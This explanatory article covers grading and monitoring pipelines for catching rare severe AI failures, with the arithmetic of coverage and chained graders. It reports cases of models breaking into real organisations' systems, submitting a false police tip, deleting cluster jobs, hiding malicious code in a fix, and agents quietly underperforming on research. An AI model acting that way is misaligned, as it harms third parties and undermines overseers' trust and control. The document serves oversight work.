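# Designing multi-stage automated and human grading pipelines for rare severe model failures

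## What a grading pipeline does and why rare failures strain it

A grading pipeline is a sequence of checks that an AI developer or evaluator runs on stored records of model behaviour to find those that contain serious harm. Most of the checks are automated, and humans do the last one. Each check, or stage, passes some records on and drops the rest. Developers build pipelines because AI systems produce far more records than people can read, and the worst behaviour appears in very few of them.

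The record is a transcript of everything in one model run: the prompts, the model's reasoning where the developer logs it, its replies, and its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, along with their results. A chatbot's transcript may be a page long. Transcripts can be much longer for agents, which are systems that work through a task on their own by using tools in a loop. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of thousands of actions and millions of tokens (fragments of words) on a single task.

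### Why people read transcripts, and why they can't read them all

Most tests of AI agents check the final result and record a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this discards much of the information a safety evaluator needs. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that deletes an entire branch of a code repository. And an agent can pass by reaching the right answer through steps that nobody would have allowed. Transcripts also reveal more ordinary problems. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists bugs, refusals and misreported progress among the things that a score doesn't show.

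A case from July 2026 shows that a score can omit a severe failure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total. The exercises asked the model to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A pass on such an exercise records only that the model found the text, not whose database it went through to get it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

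Somebody has to review the transcripts, but there are too many for people to read them all. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, wrote in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) that the number of models and benchmarks it covers made manual review of every transcript infeasible. If a developer has 1,000,000 stored transcripts and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all once takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. Ten minutes is also optimistic, since the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Agents are also taking on longer tasks, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* cites that trend as a main reason for AI-assisted review.

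### The usual shape of a pipeline

Most grading pipelines run quick checks first and slower ones later. A quick scan, such as a text rule that searches for particular strings or a small trained classifier, covers every transcript. Whatever it flags goes to a stronger grader, usually a language model with written instructions about what to look for. A filter then removes some of the flags or ranks them, and a human reviewer reads what remains and gives a verdict. A "grader" is any of the automated checks, from the text rule to the language model. Many graders produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. The discard pile is all the transcripts that drop out before a reviewer sees them.

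Anthropic followed this order when it widened its search after the July incidents. The company gathered about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. The scan ruled out 98% of them at very little cost per transcript, but the remainder was still too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed it. The search found the known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

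Other organisations arrange the stages differently. CAISI skips the low-compute scan and has three different language models read each transcript and rate their confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. In its published results, it counts cases where the average is 5 or more. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has more layers. It starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states instead of its text, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The simplest arrangement has two stages, as in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, where monitor models flag suspicious transcripts and people judge the flags.

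Cost is the main reason not to use the best grader on everything. Kirgis and colleagues concede that having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times can cost too much. But a cheap scan only finds what its designer thought to look for. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to measure how often models had refused to carry out cybersecurity exercises. The search found a few cases. When they read further by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words, and the phrasing varied from one generation of models to the next. A scan for web addresses is more reliable because a model that reaches the internet will nearly always leave an address in the record, but many failures leave no such trace.

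### One grader and a million transcripts

Suppose 20 of the developer's 1,000,000 transcripts contain a severe failure, meaning behaviour that meets a written definition of critical harm or near-harm, whatever caused it. The prevalence, or share of transcripts with such a failure, is then 1 in 50,000. Real rates can be higher or much lower. Anthropic's July review found one bad run in about 23,500. The later search covered 481 million transcripts that included seven such runs, or one in roughly 69 million.

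Suppose a good first-stage grader has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the severe failures that reach it (machine-learning papers often call this recall). Its specificity is 99%, meaning it drops 99% of the harmless transcripts. Its false-positive rate is the remaining 1%, which it flags by mistake.

This grader flags 19 of the 20 severe failures. It also flags 1% of the 999,980 harmless transcripts, or about 10,000, so the next stage receives about 10,019 transcripts. The grader's precision, meaning the share of flagged transcripts that are severe failures, is 19 divided by 10,019, or about 0.19%. Someone reading the flagged transcripts in random order would get through more than 500, on average, for each severe failure.

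In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Before grading, the odds that a given transcript contains a severe failure are 1 to 49,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 95% over 1%, or 95. This raises the odds to about 1 to 526. A 95-fold increase is a lot of information from a single automated check, but the odds are still long because severe failures are so rare.

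The same grader looks quite different when failures are common:

| Severe failures per million | Correctly flagged | Harmless but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 19 | 10,000 | 0.19% |

Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a grader by hand on a balanced sample, with similar numbers of transcripts that contain the behaviour and transcripts that don't. This is sensible because a random sample would contain almost no failures to test on. The example grader would have a precision of 99% on an evenly split sample, but that figure won't carry over to real use, where failures are much rarer. Its sensitivity and specificity may carry over if the test cases resemble the real ones.

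*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) includes a version of this calculation for a much harder task. Auditors examined records of AI safety research and stated how confident they were that the model had sabotaged the work. At one confidence threshold, after 90 minutes, they caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. Suppose sabotage made up 1% of real cases, which is 500 times the prevalence in the example, and the auditors' error rates stayed the same. Then 90 minutes of work ending in a flag would raise the probability of sabotage only from 1% to about 1.6%.

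Reducing the example grader's false-positive rate would raise its precision far more than catching more failures would. If it caught all 20 failures, its precision would rise from 0.19% to 0.20%. If it kept its 95% sensitivity and cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, precision would rise to about 1.9%. When failures are this rare, the false-positive rate determines almost all of the workload at the next stage. Making a given grader stricter means raising its threshold, which generally makes it miss some of the 19 failures it would otherwise catch.

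Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that a grader classifies correctly, is no help in choosing a grader here, because it favors one that catches no severe failures. The example grader is right about 19 of the 20 severe failures and about 989,980 harmless transcripts, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A grader that flags nothing is right about all 999,980 harmless transcripts and wrong about the 20 failures, so its accuracy is 99.998%.

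### Screening in medicine

Doctors worked on this problem long before people graded model transcripts. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy gave "sensitivity" and "specificity" their modern medical use in a 1947 paper on the reliability of X-ray diagnosis, which mass screening had made a pressing question. Screening programmes test large numbers of people who feel well, and nearly all of them don't have the disease, so even a good test produces more false alarms than true positives.

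The standard answer is to test in sequence. In many bowel cancer programmes, people first take a cheap stool test at home, and those with a positive result go on to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The colonoscopy is better at finding cancer, but it is expensive and unpleasant and carries some risk, so it is impractical to give one to the whole population every other year. Programmes therefore use the stool test to choose who gets one. They can tolerate many false positives, because the colonoscopy will clear those people, but far fewer missed cancers, because people with a negative result aren't sent for a colonoscopy.

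Grading pipelines use this design, but they usually lack the later chances to catch a missed case that medical screening has. Screening programmes invite people back after a year or two. A cancer that the test missed will also often cause symptoms eventually, so the patient will see a doctor and the programme can record the miss. A severe failure in a dropped transcript goes unnoticed unless somebody outside complains or the developer deliberately reviews the discarded transcripts.

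### Misses and false alarms

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless transcript that it flags, and a miss is a severe failure that it drops. In the example, the grader makes about 10,000 false alarms and one miss. Every false alarm goes on to a later stage, where a better grader or a person can correct it, though this takes time. The miss is worse because no later stage receives the roughly 990,000 transcripts the grader discards, so none can recover the failure among them. Later stages can also miss failures that they do receive. Reviewers who find 19 severe failures can't tell from the flagged transcripts whether the grader dropped a twentieth.

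Anthropic's fourth incident is an example. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search for test runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed a set of them. Anthropic found these in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one contained another break-in, dating from January. This was a gap in coverage, the share of transcripts that the first stage examines, rather than a grading error, but the effect was the same. The July results contained no hint of a fourth incident, and the company found it only because it was gathering files for another purpose.

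Errors near the end of a pipeline leave a record that can be reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false positives. The warnings were about faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), some of which stayed in use longer than they should have. This was a serious mistake, but the flags and the reviewers' decisions could still be checked. When the first scan misses a failure, there is no flag or human decision to check.

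All this seems to favor a first stage that flags generously, at least when flags are easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues argue that for rare events such as a coding agent deleting a database, the evaluator should concentrate on avoiding misses, because true cases are few and easy to confirm by hand. That seems right for deleted databases, since a reviewer can settle most flags at a glance. It is much less clear for something like sabotage, where auditors did only a little better than chance after 90 minutes. At 90 minutes a flag, reviewing the 10,019 flags in the example would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person, and many of the verdicts would still be wrong.

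## Deciding which failures count as severe and which transcripts get graded

The example so far has assumed that 20 of the million transcripts contain a severe failure. Before any grader runs, somebody has to write down what counts as one. Epidemiologists call this a case definition, and they use it so that different hospitals in an outbreak count patients by the same criteria. The graders' instructions, the reviewers' verdicts and any later measurement of sensitivity all depend on this definition.

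### Writing the definition

CAISI's instructions for its AI reviewers are a good template. They list the kinds of cheating to expect on each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude under each, and an "other" category for anything else. The reviewer model also gets the test's original score and the intended solution, since a shortcut is hard to recognise without knowing how the task was meant to be solved. It must justify each score and cite the relevant message numbers, so a person can go straight to the passage.

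Suppose the developer in the example counts a failure as severe if the model entered, changed or destroyed a system or data that its task gave it no permission to touch, and the owner suffered a serious loss or plausibly could have. A break-in at a real company counts, even if the model believed it was in an exercise, but an attack on a fictional company's machine inside a sealed test doesn't, though the commands may look identical. Without that exclusion, a grader would flag nearly every run of a cybersecurity test. The definition should also include an example of near-harm, such as a model wiping a live database that an engineer happens to restore from a forgotten copy.

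Narrow descriptions of behaviour are easier to apply than a general instruction to look for misalignment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a review of 8,600 real transcripts that used detailed instructions for just two behaviours: overselling success (for example, declaring an incomplete task done) and weakening the processes that monitor or review the agent.

It's better to leave motive out of the definition of a severe failure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, covers harm that the model causes as a side effect as well as harm it intends, but excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. That scope makes sense for a document about misaligned models, but in a pipeline it would force graders to work out why a model did something before flagging it, which is sometimes impossible. *Anthropic's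 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes a case in which an agent outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. A pipeline should surface such a case whether or not the harm was intended, and investigators can examine the cause afterwards.

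Failures nobody has thought of are the hardest to define. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists what its internal monitors look for, including deceiving users, weakening security, sabotaging the task and making agents harder to observe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the list and proposes adding a category for anything the monitor can't explain. He's probably right that strange transcripts are worth reviewing even when they turn out harmless. But a category that vague will produce many flags, so a developer who adds it should probably give it a small, separate allowance of reviewers' time.

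### Actions, transcripts and groups of transcripts

The developer also has to choose whether a grader judges at one time a single action (such as one command), a whole transcript, or a group of related transcripts.

Single actions are short and cheap to grade, and a fast enough grader can block one before it runs. But they lack context. For example, a command that deletes a folder is fine if the user asked for it. One of Anthropic's two internal monitors reads only what the model wrote, while the other also reads the prompt, so only the second can check a deletion against the request. Some harm also consists of steps that look ordinary individually because agents often take similar steps in honest work. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, which ai.rud.is summarises, an agent registered accounts, proposed a change to an open-source project with malicious code inside a real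 bug fix, and used a second account to approve it.

False alarms also accumulate over the actions in a transcript. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a transcript with 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To keep the false-positive rate for whole transcripts at 1%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.005%. Errors within a transcript tend to cluster, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the false-positive rate per action is still a poor predictor of how many transcripts will reach the next stage.

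Whole transcripts supply the context, and they are the unit in the running example, but grading them one at a time still misses harm that extends over several runs. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another commentary on the August document, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while doing alignment research. One agent had concerns about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and it took three days for somebody to notice the slow progress and open the notebook. Few definitions would call this severe, but a grader who read only a later agent's run might have just seen an agent polishing a technique.

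The same problem arises with outside attackers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen people use compromised accounts or keys to attack the customers who own them, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests. This is one reason it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

Grading groups of transcripts takes more computing, and somebody has to decide whether to link them by user, by shared file, or by main agent and sub-agents. Links are hard to recover later if nobody recorded them. A sensible compromise is to grade single transcripts first, store the user, file and agent identifiers with each one, and run a slower check over the groups. Grouping also helps avoid overcounting. The six bad runs in Anthropic's July review affected three organisations, and a developer who treats them as six separate incidents will overestimate how many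 kinds of failure the pipeline can find.

### Scoring severity and probability separately

Many graders return one number for how worrying a transcript is, which mixes up how bad the behaviour would be with how likely it is that the behaviour happened. Suppose one transcript contains faint signs that an agent destroyed a customer's only copy of its records, and another contains conclusive evidence that an agent exaggerated its test results. A grader could reasonably give both a 4 out of 10. If the threshold is 5, the pipeline discards both, though a person should read the first.

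It's better to ask separately how severe the failure would be if the suspicion were correct and how likely the suspicion is to be correct. One transcript might get 9 for severity and 20% for probability, and another 3 and 95%.

Multiplying severity by probability brings the problem back. The lost records score 1.8 and the exaggerated results 2.85, so the trivial case ranks higher. Multiplying counts a 9 as three times as bad as a 3, but the real ratio of harm may be in the thousands. Severity scores of this kind only give an order, so a developer should use them to sort transcripts into classes and set a lower probability threshold for the worst class.

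Averaging over several graders can also hide one grader's strong concern. CAISI's cut-off is an average confidence of 5, which excludes a case that one reviewer rates 10 and the other two rate 2, because the average is 4.7. That seems reasonable for CAISI's purpose of estimating how often models cheat, but when the failure could be catastrophic, one very confident grader out of three should be enough to send the transcript on. CAISI does separate consequence from confidence in one way, by letting reviewers add a mark when the cheating led directly to a successful solution.

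Severity scores also need to account for luck, because a dangerous action may happen to do little harm. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, describes the real-world impact of all four as minimal, and ranks them well below the cybersecurity incidents. That seems fair as a judgement of what happened, but a false tip in a murder case could have wasted detectives'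 time or worse. The grader should score what the action could plausibly have led to, and reviewers can record the actual damage in a separate field.

### Targets for sensitivity and time

Once the classes are defined, the developer can set two targets for each: the share of failures that must receive a correct human verdict, and the longest acceptable time between a failure and that verdict. The figures below are illustrative.

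| Class | Example | Target pipeline sensitivity | Longest time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Break-in at a real organisation | 90% | 1 day |
| Serious | False report to the police | 75% | 1 week |
| Minor | Exaggerated test results | Enough to follow the trend | 3 months |

The police tip would have missed the one-week target by a long way. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent and that it didn't seem to divert police resources. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the form. During those 81 days, the people who could have been misled had no warning from Anthropic, the only organisation able to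 give one. If detectives had pursued the lead, they would have wasted more time with every week of delay.

A fast response can't make up for slow detection. In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. By then, access had been possible for several weeks.

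The target for detection time should run until someone who understands the finding and can act on it has a verdict. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed in July had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The same letter cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI's detection time would look much better than it was if it were measured only until someone first saw something odd.

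A pipeline that reads stored transcripts overnight can't prevent harm that happens within minutes, as in some break-ins. It can only limit what follows. After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. A developer who sets a target of minutes needs this kind of control as well as a pipeline.

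### Coverage as the stage before the first stage

No target means much for transcripts that no grader examines. Incomplete coverage works like one more stage, except that it drops transcripts without looking at them. If coverage is c, and the rest of the pipeline has a sensitivity of s for the failures it does examine, then:

chance of catching a given failure = c × s

The chance of missing it is 1 − cs. If the same kind of failure happens n times, independently, the chance of missing every one is (1 − cs)^n, so:

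chance of catching at least one of n = 1 − (1 − cs)^n

Suppose s is 90%, a little below the first-stage grader's 95% because later stages lose some failures too. At full coverage, the pipeline has a 90% chance of catching a single occurrence and a 99% chance of catching at least one of two. At 0.2% coverage, cs is 0.0018, and it takes about 1,660 occurrences to reach a 95% chance of catching at least one. On average, the first discovery comes after about 556 occurrences, or about a year and a half if the failure happens once a day.

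Real coverage varies this much within one company. The August Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic's sampling rates for most internal users. The last column below uses the formula with the assumed 90% sensitivity, which isn't Anthropic's figure, and treats each failure as contained in one sampled piece of output.

| Internal traffic | Share examined | Occurrences for a 95% chance of catching one |
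|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 2 |
| Potentially impactful tool calls, from the most common coding-agent software | 25% | 12 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 66 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,660 |
| All traffic, as an inconsistent extra | 0.02% | about 16,600 |

The monitor that also reads prompts receives the 25% sample and everything the first monitor flags. At the final stage, researchers read about 50 runs a week. In the running example, the 0.2% rate would give the developer a 3.5% chance of catching at least one of the 20 severe failures.

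These are samples of individual outputs, so the unit of grading matters again. If each of 20 outputs in a transcript reveals the failure on its own, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If a grader needs to see three particular outputs together to recognise the failure, and each output is sampled independently, the chance of including all three is 1 in 8,000. Sampling 5% of whole transcripts would give a 5% chance in both cases. It's better to sample whole transcripts for failures that graders can only recognise in context.

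Anthropic relies on repetition in its own risk assessment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* argues that a misaligned model would probably try harmful actions many times, that many attempts would fall on monitored traffic, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that the company could then respond. This argument follows the formula, and it's reasonable for failures that a model repeats. It gives little assurance about a single severe failure, where n is 1 and the chance of discovery is just cs. It also depends on the occurrences being independent. If a grader's 90% sensitivity means that it always catches nine kinds of failure and never the tenth, it will miss the tenth kind even if it occurs a thousand times. And if every occurrence is in traffic with zero coverage, the chance of catching one stays at zero however large n becomes.

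The break-ins happened in an area with little monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

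A larger gap, unrelated to sampling, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the model. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk.

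Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with a possible dual use. This is fairly reassuring about the period, though it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises such content. Anthropic concluded that similar gaps it doesn't know about had become more likely.

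Two precautions take little effort. A developer that turns off a blocking control should always keep recording what the control would have blocked, as *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also says. The developer should also list every source of model traffic and compare how many transcripts each source produces with how many reach the first stage. A source that produces millions of transcripts, none of which arrive, would stand out within a day. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment, which would let outsiders make a rough version of the same comparison.

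### Spreading a limited sample

If the developer can't grade everything, it has to choose between sampling all traffic at the same rate and sampling risky traffic more heavily. Suppose it can grade 100,000 of the 1,000,000 transcripts. A uniform 10% sample would include, on average, two of the 20 severe failures.

Now suppose the developer picks out 50,000 transcripts as high risk, say those of agents with internet access. It examines all of them and spends the other half of its budget on the remaining 950,000, which gives those a coverage of about 5.3%. The result depends on how good the guess was:

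| Where the 20 failures are | Examined with uniform sampling | Examined with weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in the high-risk group, 5 elsewhere | 2.0 | 15.3 |
| 1 in the high-risk group, 19 elsewhere | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All 20 elsewhere | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A good guess about which transcripts are high-risk multiplies the number of failures that get graded by more than seven. If the high-risk group contains no more than its proportional share of failures, the guess doesn't change that number on average. A completely wrong guess only halves it, because the developer still samples from all transcripts.

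Severe failures seem to cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four of its break-ins occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that one outside partner had built, and the later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A developer who had sampled that partner's evaluations heavily would have had a far better chance of finding the break-ins early. But a developer can easily guess wrong about where to sample, as Anthropic did when it gave its fullest coverage to its internal coding agents rather than to evaluations.

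For this reason, no category of traffic should have a sampling rate of zero. Anthropic leaves out steps in which the model calls no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. Mowshowitz objects that a model can plan in those steps or try to persuade the user of something, and argues for a small random chance of examining any output, however harmless it seems. A 1% minimum rate would mean grading only 9,500 of the 950,000 lower-risk transcripts. A failure would still have to occur about 330 times for there to be a 95% chance of catching one instance, so this rate can reveal a common problem in traffic assumed to be safe but will almost certainly miss a single severe failure.

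## How severe failures are lost from one stage to the next

Even a transcript that gets graded has to pass every later stage before a person can give a correct verdict on it. Each stage drops some of the severe failures it receives, and these losses compound, so a pipeline can lose about a third of the failures even when each stage looks good on its own.

### The arithmetic of stages in series

From here on, the running example assumes full coverage. The first grader flags 19 of the 20 severe failures along with 10,000 harmless transcripts. A second grader, a language model with written instructions, reads everything the first one flagged. It passes on 90% of the severe failures and 5% of the harmless transcripts, which leaves an average of 17.1 failures and 500 harmless transcripts. Human reviewers read all 517 and miss 20% of the failures, partly because people tend to overlook things they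 rarely find.

| Stage | Severe failures received | Passed on or confirmed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 20 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Second grader | 19 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Reviewers | 17.1 | 13.7 | 3.4 |

In general:

pipeline sensitivity = coverage × sensitivity of stage 1 × sensitivity of stage 2 × ...

The pipeline's overall sensitivity is 1 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, well short of the developer's 90% target for critical failures. Three equally good stages would each need a sensitivity of about 96.5% to reach that target.

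The reviewers lose more failures than both graders combined. A perfect first grader would raise the final count from 13.7 to only 14.4, a perfect second grader to 15.2, and perfect reviewers to 17.1. A developer who has focused only on the first scan may therefore have chosen the stage where further improvement would raise the final count least. The reviewers' misses are also easier to recover, because someone can reread the 517 transcripts.

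A stage can also lose transcripts that it fails to grade, for example because the call to the grader times out or the transcript is too long. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, studied this problem in automated red-teaming, where a scorer judges whether each attack on a model succeeded. They found that when PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool, couldn't score an attack, it recorded the attack as failed. They expect scoring to fail more often on successful attacks, because the responses to those attacks are more likely to arrive truncated or blocked.

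Something similar could easily happen with severe failures, which may be more common in long, messy runs. If the second grader couldn't process 10% of the severe failures it received and the pipeline treated these as harmless, the grader's sensitivity would drop from 90% to 81%, and the whole pipeline's to about 62%. The remedy is to give every grader a third outcome, "could not grade", and to send transcripts with that outcome to another grader or a person.

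### Likelihood ratios

The second grader cuts the number of transcripts reviewers have to read from 10,019 to 517 and raises the share containing a severe failure from 0.19% to 3.3%.

The same result follows from the odds, which each flag multiplies by the grader's likelihood ratio (its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate):

odds after two flags = odds before × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2

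The first grader's ratio is 95, as before, and the second's is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Together they multiply the odds by 1,710, from 1:49,999 to about 1:29.

Adding a third grader as good as the second would cut the reviewers' queue to about 40 transcripts and raise precision to 38%. But it would also filter out another 1.7 severe failures, and pipeline sensitivity would fall to about 62% unless the reviewers became more accurate with the shorter queue.

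Noumi and colleagues work through a case with more common events and weaker graders. Their first scorer catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, its precision is only 14%. Adding a second judge that catches 85% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones raises precision to 57%. Both precision figures are calculated from assumed error rates, and the second also assumes that the two graders make errors independently.

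Independence here means that once we know whether a transcript contains a severe failure, one grader's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Independent graders can still agree often, because two good graders will both flag most severe failures and drop most harmless transcripts. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says that medical researchers commonly assume conditional independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other. A developer who validates each grader separately also lacks data on how its graders depend on each other.

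### Series and parallel rules

The pipeline described so far follows a series rule, in which a transcript counts only if every stage flags it. A parallel rule sends a transcript on if any of several graders flags it. The series rule produces fewer false alarms than the parallel rule but loses more failures.

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modelled both rules for COVID-19 tests. They assumed a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and independent errors. In a population of 100,000 with 50 infections, the series rule found 32 infections and produced 60 false positives, while the parallel rule found 48 and produced 4,938. The series rule needed only 3,034 laboratory tests because only people with a positive rapid test took one.

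The difference is larger in the running example because severe failures are rarer. Suppose the developer runs both graders on all 1,000,000 transcripts, the second grader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and the two make independent errors. The parallel rule would send reviewers 19.9 of the 20 failures, along with about 59,500 harmless transcripts. Reviewers would need about 9,900 hours to read them at ten minutes each, compared with 86 hours for the series queue. If they still recognised 80% of the failures they read, the parallel rule would raise the number of failures found from 13.7 to 15.9.

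A parallel rule is therefore most useful early in the pipeline, for combining cheap graders whose flags go to another automated stage. It can also suit the worst class of failures. The alternative to CAISI's average suggested earlier is a parallel rule with a high threshold, because it sends a transcript on when even one of three graders is very confident.

### When graders miss the same failures

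Suppose the developer tests the two graders separately on the same known failures and finds sensitivities of 95% and 90%. In a group of 20 failures, the first grader misses one and the second misses two. Their combined sensitivity depends on whether those misses overlap.

If the second grader's two misses include the failure that the first missed, the series rule loses two failures and passes on 18. If the misses are all different, it loses three and passes on 17. The parallel rule loses one failure in the first case and none in the second.

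| Overlap between misses | Series sensitivity | Parallel sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% |
| What independence predicts | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| As much as possible | 90% | 95% |

In symbols, with sensitivities s₁ and s₂:

series sensitivity = s₁s₂ + d

parallel sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − d

The covariance, d, is the share of failures that both graders flag minus the share that independence predicts. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that the graders' individual accuracies limit how large or small d can be. Here d must lie between −0.005 and 0.045.

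Shared misses slightly help a series of graders, because a failure that the first grader has already dropped can't be lost again. When the misses overlap as much as possible, the second grader catches 94.7% of the failures it receives, although it catches only 90% of all failures. In the running example, the second grader catches 90% of the failures that reach it, so the figure of 17.1 doesn't depend on the graders' misses being independent.

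Shared misses are a serious problem in a parallel design. If the two graders' misses were independent, the pair would miss one failure in 200. With maximum overlap, the pair misses one in 20, the same as the first grader alone, so the second grader adds false alarms and cost without catching any more failures.

Graders that catch different kinds of failure work well in parallel, where either can flag a case, but poorly in series, where both must. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the COVID-19 virus and an antibody test. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is likely to be negative. Accepting a positive result from either test would cover both periods, but requiring both would miss many people who had been infected. Similarly, one grader might recognise break-ins from the commands an agent ran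 and another from what the agent wrote about them. Requiring both flags would lose every break-in that shows up in only one of those places.

### When graders raise the same false alarms

The main threat to graders run in series is that they share false alarms. The second grader is meant to remove the first one's false flags, but it can't remove those on harmless transcripts that mislead both graders.

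Suppose some share of the first grader's 10,000 false flags are on transcripts that the second grader also always flags, and the second grader passes 5% of the rest. The table keeps the number of severe failures at 17.1.

| Share of false flags that always mislead both | Harmless transcripts in the human queue | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 0.32% |
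| 100% | 10,000 | 0.17% |

Even a 10% overlap nearly triples the reviewers' workload. In the last row, the second grader lowers precision slightly from 0.19%, because it removes some severe failures and no false alarms.

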